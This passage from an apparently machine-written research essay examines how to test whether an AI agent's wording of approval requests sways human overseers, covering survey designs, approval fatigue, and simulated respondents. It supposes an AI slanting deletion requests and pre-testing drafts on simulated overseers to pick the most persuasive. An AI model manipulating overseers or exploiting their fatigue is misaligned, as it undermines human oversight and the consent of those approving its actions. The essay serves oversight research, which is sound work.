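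Random checks can miss rare problems. If 100 of the 10,000 requests are manipulative, a random sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one. If only four are manipulative, the chance is 15%. A sensible policy is to test every request whose action is irreversible and high-stakes, and a random fraction of the rest.

### An overseer meets a question fresh only once

So far, the respondents have been a group, but the AI's question usually goes to one person, such as the engineer responsible for the servers. The company wants to know how likely *she* is to approve under each wording. She will answer only once, yes or no, so nobody can observe these probabilities.

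The same problem arises in Armstrong's violin example, where one or two questions about the price are enough to change the person's attitude to the violin. Once the engineer has thought about whether to delete the logs, they will already have a view when they read a second wording.

The tester can ask other people like the overseer. If she is typical of the people in the server-log test, and the AI's wording never makes anyone say no who would otherwise have said yes, there is a 24% chance that a yes from her depended on that wording. But the more closely the other people must resemble her, the fewer there are to ask. If the company has 30 engineers who could do her job, each wording gets 15 answers, and the test can reliably detect only a gap in approval rates of about 50 percentage points or more.

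Another option is to show her the second version weeks later, when she may have forgotten the first. By then, the storage may be full or an auditor may have asked for the old logs, so a change in her answer may have nothing to do with the wording. If she approved the deletion, the logs are gone and the second question can only be hypothetical. People also give different answers to the same question at different times, so one changed answer from one engineer is very weak evidence that the wording mattered.

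The tester can also use other questions of the same kind to learn how the overseer reacts to wording. Armstrong suggests this for a violin that the person has priced only once. If the person's valuations of many other objects depend on the time of day and on words such as "handmade", the AI can apply that pattern to the violin's price. This works only if the same quirks affect how people value different objects.

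The test can randomise the wording of approval requests that the engineer has to answer anyway. Suppose she gets 400 requests over a few months, and a random half use an independent writer's wording instead of the AI's. If she approves about half of the requests, 200 answers per wording are enough to detect a 14-point gap in approval rates. Because the split is random, her tiredness and growing experience affect both halves about equally. The independent writer has to word 200 requests, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, but the engineer does no extra work.

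The result is an average over her requests. If the AI's phrasing sways her on storage but not on security, the average would be misleading for both. It still seems the best substitute when testing a single overseer, because the answers are her own, she gives them at work, and real decisions depend on them.

### Asking the same people twice

When there are several overseers but too few for a split ballot, the tester can show each one both versions and compare the two answers. Survey researchers call this a repeated-measures design. It is more precise than a split ballot because each person's general leanings cancel out, but the first answer may affect the second.

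Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) measured both effects in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six well-known survey experiments on 13,163 American adults from three sources. For each experiment, they randomly assigned people to answer either once or twice. Three experiments varied the question itself, including the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The other three gave people information or arguments and asked the same question before and after.

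With samples of equal size, asking twice reduced the standard error by a median of 49%. The reduction ranged from 31% to 69% and was over 50% in all the experiments that varied the question. But asking twice also shrank the effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%). In the sample that a survey organisation had recruited at random, the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" fell from 20 points to 16 on the answer scale.

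So earlier versions do contaminate later answers, though modestly. An earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found no significant contamination across six experiments, but it had far fewer participants. In Jordan and colleagues' three experiments that varied the question, the average shrinkage was 15% and not statistically significant. It rises to 23% without one result, in which asking twice made the effect of a methadone clinic's distance much larger. Jordan and colleagues excluded that result after seeing it, so the 23% is less reliable. Only the welfare experiment resembles a rewording, because the other two changed the substance of the question, such as how far away the clinic would be.

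Even so, the gain in precision outweighs the loss in effect size. Halving the standard error does as much as recruiting about four times as many people, and a 20% smaller effect reduces that advantage to about two and a half times. To detect a 10-point gap, the tester would need about 310 people instead of 784. But each person answers twice, so the number of answers falls only to about 630. A repeated-measures design is therefore mainly useful when few people are available, since it saves little of their total time.

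Researchers often put the two questions as far apart as possible so that people forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance from zero to about 20 survey items and found that it hardly mattered. If anything, each extra item between the questions made the measured effect about 1% smaller. They warn that people with longer gaps had also taken part in more of the other experiments in between. Both questions were in the same survey, so the study doesn't show whether waiting for weeks would help.

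Memory of the first answer may still affect the second. In the experiments that repeated the same question, 30% of answers changed, and in half of those cases people said their view had stayed the same. The effect shrank by 54% among people who correctly described whether their answer had changed, but by only 2% among the others. People who remember their first answer could be trying to stay consistent with it, which would explain this pattern. Jordan and colleagues treat the pattern cautiously because the information they gave people also made those people more likely to misjudge the change.

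An engineer who approved a real deletion is more likely to remember it than someone who answered a survey question about foreign aid, and she has to defend the decision to her colleagues. Contamination is therefore probably worse for approval questions than in these surveys, so it is more important to analyse people's first answers separately.

### When overseers stop reading

All of this assumes that overseers read the question, but many don't, because agents ask them so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a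 high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do read a question when it seems to matter.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Even so, 17% is a low refusal rate for people who had seen few prompts.

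Independent evidence supports this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that participants became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent approve its own actions because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom.

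Fatigue makes a wording test harder to interpret. A tired overseer who approves everything unread will approve both the AI's wording and the reference wording, so the test will show no wording effect. That result is correct, but the overseer's approval carries no information. High approval rates also mean that more people are needed to detect the remaining differences. If a slanted wording raises approval from 95% to 97%, refusals fall by two fifths, but detecting the change takes about 1,500 people per wording.

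Paid respondents arrive fresh, so they may react to words that a tired overseer would miss. The tester could imitate working conditions by showing each respondent 50 routine prompts before the one being tested. At 8 seconds each, those prompts take almost seven minutes, and the 784 people needed to detect a 10-point gap would spend a combined 99 hours or so on the test instead of 13.

Testing the company's own overseers adds to the workload that tires them. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day spends between 13 minutes and an hour on them, based on the times in experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. Giving each overseer 40 test questions over a month would add about two a day, which is tolerable. If 40 engineers each answered all 400 questions of an audit in a month, each would have about 20 more a day.

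In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI systems for long periods weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They want companies to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and slow them down at important moments. They draw on decades of research into automation but don't test these remedies on approval questions. Rotation would also help the tester, because each new overseer would not have seen the questions before.

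Yan's results suggest that asking people less often isn't enough to stop them approving actions that go beyond their instructions. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. When a model handled the safer actions and asked about only ten, people approved 46%. A third group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, but these included only the kinds of action they had asked to decide on. Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that cutting hundreds of prompts would fail.

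Overseers may make better use of extra time by reading a fuller question than by answering a second wording of a brief one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. They approved 24% when the screen also showed the user's original instructions and linked the action to the earlier steps that led to it. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Removing the 16-point slant from the server-log question would bring a smaller improvement, though the volunteers were judging staged requests and the analysis was exploratory.

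## Can simulated respondents replace real overseers?

Simulated respondents are language models that answer in place of people. Each answer usually costs a fraction of a cent, so the \$4,500 test with 21 wordings would cost a few dollars. A model can also answer every wording of a question without remembering the others. But models can replace people in these tests only if the wordings that sway models also sway people by about the same amount, and the evidence so far is that they often don't.

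To simulate an overseer, the tester gives the model a short profile, the question and the permitted answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) built profiles by drawing each person's race, age, gender, politics and church attendance from the figures in a large American election survey. A profile for the server logs might read: "You are a 41-year-old engineer who has maintained this company's servers for six years. You once lost important data. Answer only 'Approve', 'Do not approve' or 'I need more information'." The tester runs hundreds of profiles through each wording and compares the approval rates as if real people had answered.

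### Right direction, wrong size

The most favourable evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, later published in *Nature*. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the simulated results correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

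A correlation ignores scale, though. If a model exaggerated every effect fivefold, its results would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found something close to this in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used simulated respondents to repeat an experiment in which Americans read a short news-style passage, on a subject such as crime or terrorism, and then gave their views on federal spending. With one model, Qwen3.8, the pattern of effects again correlated at 0.85 with the human pattern. But the passages moved views on their own subjects by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among people. With another model, Gemma 4, the average was 0.45. More elaborate profiles reduced the effects to between 0.31 and 0.48, still several times the human average.

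Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, ran the same analysis on people and on three models. The 522 people had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them also saw labels giving an AI's assessment of each headline. The researchers turned every rating into a prompt that described the person's politics and, where they knew it, age, gender and education. The labels had a significant effect on the ratings from people and from all three models:

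| Respondents | Variation in ratings due to the labels | Gap between headlines favouring the other side and their own |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | About 0 |

The 16.8% probably exaggerates how far Llama's ratings moved, because the percentage rises when the ratings vary less for other reasons. Llama's ratings did not vary with whether a headline favoured the person's side, and the researchers had set the models to give the same answer every time. Even so, a tester who had used only Llama would have badly misjudged the labels' effect.

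GPT-5.2 came closest to people here, but a newer and larger model isn't always better. When Bang and colleagues simulated opinions on issues such as climate and taxes, GPT-6.1-Sol gave the most stereotyped answers of their three models. Party loyalty explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among people. (GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made the answers more uniform.)

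Models can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated results with published human findings. Where people had shown an effect, half the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Helm and Priebe's simulated shoppers preferred sneakers with some models and boots with others, even within the same model family. Their permutation test can establish that one model's shoppers prefer sneakers, but not which model resembles real shoppers.

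Adding more simulated people doesn't help, because they all share the model's errors. Those errors can also be larger within groups than overall. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) found that simulated answers were off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The group errors were larger because the model pulled every group towards an even split. They published the study with Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the result.

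### Do models react to wording as people do?

Most of these experiments changed what people read before a question, while a wording test changes the question itself. The clearest comparisons use choices like the disease problem, which presents the same options as gains or as losses. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* includes a framing task of this kind. People reversed their choice between the two wordings, but the simulated participants often chose the certain option under both, so a tester relying on them would have missed a large wording effect.

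*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) suggests that even a realistic-looking framing effect may have the wrong cause. When given no profile, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the certain option under both wordings. A framing effect appeared when the prompt named the experiment. With one of the profiles, naming the experiment reversed the effect, so that the model tended to choose the gamble when the options described gains. The effect was larger in an unfamiliar scenario than in the textbook one, so the model wasn't just repeating the published percentages. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and answered accordingly.

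Other models react far more than people do. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), rewording the prompt in a logically equivalent way raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether letting models first read cards with more information would reduce the effect. The gap between framings usually shrank, but two of the six models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The same paper cites a recent study in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to such framings. So the size of a simulated wording effect can depend more on the choice of model than on the wording.

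Models can also react to a wording when people don't. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment that worded statements for or against a topic and measured how much people's beliefs changed. The wording did not significantly affect the change on any topic. In one comparison, people's average belief fell by 0.43 under one wording and 0.36 under the other, while Claude Opus 4.6 simulated drops of 0.50 and 0.13.

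### Why wording is a hard case

If simulated respondents are somewhat sensitive to phrasing, a poll on one fixed question can still be useful, but in a wording test that sensitivity is mixed up with the effect the tester wants to measure. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that all the models it tested favoured the last answer option and changed their answers when the question was paraphrased. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) reports severe sensitivity to prompt wording in a study of 18 models.

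Researchers who simulate opinion polls can adjust the question until the model's answers match people's. Chapala and colleagues asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, along with other changes, and the match improved for two of their three models. Someone testing an approval question has much less freedom to do this, because changing the question may remove the slant being tested.

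Rewording the question may also change the simulated person. In a split ballot of real people, the two groups are alike on average. A model has only a short profile and must fill in the rest, which it may do differently after reading "tidy them away" than after reading "permanently erase". The simulated engineer might become more relaxed about data in general, so the tester would be comparing two kinds of engineer. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) checks for this by putting a leading statement before a survey question, then asking the simulated person about things the statement shouldn't affect, such as income and religion.

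A simulator built on the same model as the AI under test is riskier than one built on a different model. Suppose the AI writes "tidy them away" because its training data used the phrase as a neutral way to describe deletion. The simulator learned from the same data, so it may also treat the phrase as neutral, and the test would then find no effect even if the phrase sways real overseers. The test could also find an effect that real overseers wouldn't show. If training rewarded the AI for winning approval from simulated overseers, it may have learned phrases that sway models but not people.

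The AI that writes the approval question could also use simulated respondents. Bang and colleagues warn that someone could use them to test manipulative messages at scale. For example, an AI could write 20 drafts of its question, test them on simulated respondents, and send the overseer the most persuasive one.

### Screening with models and confirming with people

Simulated respondents are more defensible as a way to decide which questions people should test. Models can try far more wordings than people could, and people then check the suspicious ones.

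The best evidence for screening comes from Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They simulated 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey in the Baltimore area by giving GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model couldn't have memorised the results. It ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), but did not reliably predict which questions would divide people most (0.31). Its simulated residents also agreed with one another more than real ones did.

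Ranking several wordings of one question is harder than ranking 22 different questions, because the differences are smaller. The model's typical error was 6 points on a 100-point scale, while the good-faith wordings in the earlier example varied by only 4 points. Some of the error would be the same for every wording and cancel out when wordings are compared, but it isn't clear how much.

Suppose again that 100 of an AI's 10,000 questions are manipulative. Models compare each question with a few reference wordings and pass on the 500 with the largest gaps, which include 60 of the manipulative ones. The 60 is invented, and a real screen might do much worse. People then test those 500. If their test catches 80% of the manipulative questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 48 manipulative questions and 22 innocent ones. About 69% of the flags are right, compared with 14% when people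 tested all 10,000. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because an innocent wording that persuades models may also be unusually persuasive to people.

Human writers would need almost 1,700 hours to write even one reference for each of the 10,000 questions, so other models would have to write the references for the screen. Human writers should then write new references for the 500 questions that reach people.

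The screen misses 40 manipulative questions, and nobody will look at them again unless the tester plans for it. People should therefore still test every irreversible, high-stakes request and a random fraction of the rest, whether or not the models flagged them. Using several models from different developers, and sending a question for human testing if any model's answers change with the wording, reduces the chance of missing a slant that one model fails to detect.

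### Correcting model answers with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many model answers with a small human sample. Suppose 200 people read the AI's wording and 60% approve. The model answers the same question on behalf of each of those 200 people and approves 75% of the time. It also answers for 10,000 other profiles from the same population and approves 78% of the time. The estimate of approval in the whole population is

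$$\hat p=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}})=60\%+0.5\times(78\%-75\%)=61.5\%$$

Here $\bar y$ is the approval rate among the 200 people, and the two $\bar f$ terms are the model's approval rates for the 10,000 profiles and for the 200 people. The model approves 15 points too often, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between the model's two averages. That difference suggests the 200 people were slightly less inclined to approve than the population, so the estimate rises slightly. The weight $\lambda$, set to 0.5 here, should be larger when the model predicts individual answers better.

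With the best weight and a very large number of model answers, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers on their behalf. A test that would otherwise need 392 people per wording to detect a 10-point gap would then need:

| Correlation between model and human answers | People needed per wording | Saving |
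|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 376 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 294 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 75 | 81% |

Even if the model predicts the wording effect perfectly, it saves nothing unless it can also predict which people are likely to approve. A short profile of each person may not be enough for that. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on European survey data. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports that basic facts about people generally predict their health better than they predict their political and social attitudes. It also finds that ordinary statistical models improve as they learn from more human answers, so a company with a long record of its overseers' decisions may not need a language model to predict future ones.

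Prediction-powered inference would help even less with the average-lean test, in which 20 people answer each wording of 400 questions. Even if models perfectly predicted the true gap for all 10,000 of the AI's questions, their predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the measured gaps, because most of the variation in the measured gaps comes from having so few people per wording. The variance of the estimated average lean would fall by about 12% at most. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when such corrections make an experiment more precise and provides software for dividing a budget between people and predictions.

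### When paid respondents use a model

A tester who pays for human answers may get model answers anyway. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones in summer 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer, though the researchers could not confirm any individual case. On Prolific, they found no sign of model use among participants they had asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers.

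Even a few respondents who answer with a model's help can distort a wording test. Suppose a wording raises approval by 4 points among people, but 10% of respondents paste the question into a model, and the wording raises the model's approval by 60 points. The measured effect is then $0.9\times4+0.1\times60=9.6$ points, more than twice the effect among people. Someone who only clicks "Approve" leaves little evidence of using a model, so the tester should ask for a short written reason afterwards and record how the respondent enters it.

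AI agents that fill in surveys on their own are a newer problem. None of Xu and Malkin's participants seem to have used one, and the agents they tried often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer. But *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites evidence from 2025 that agents can pass as people and get past standard quality checks. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods for Pew Research Center and found that checking respondents against voter records increased error because it removed genuine people.

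A company can verify its own engineers more easily than strangers online, but the engineers may also paste approval questions into a chatbot at work. If they do this routinely, the tester should allow it in the test, because the chatbot's response to the wording is then part of how the company makes decisions.
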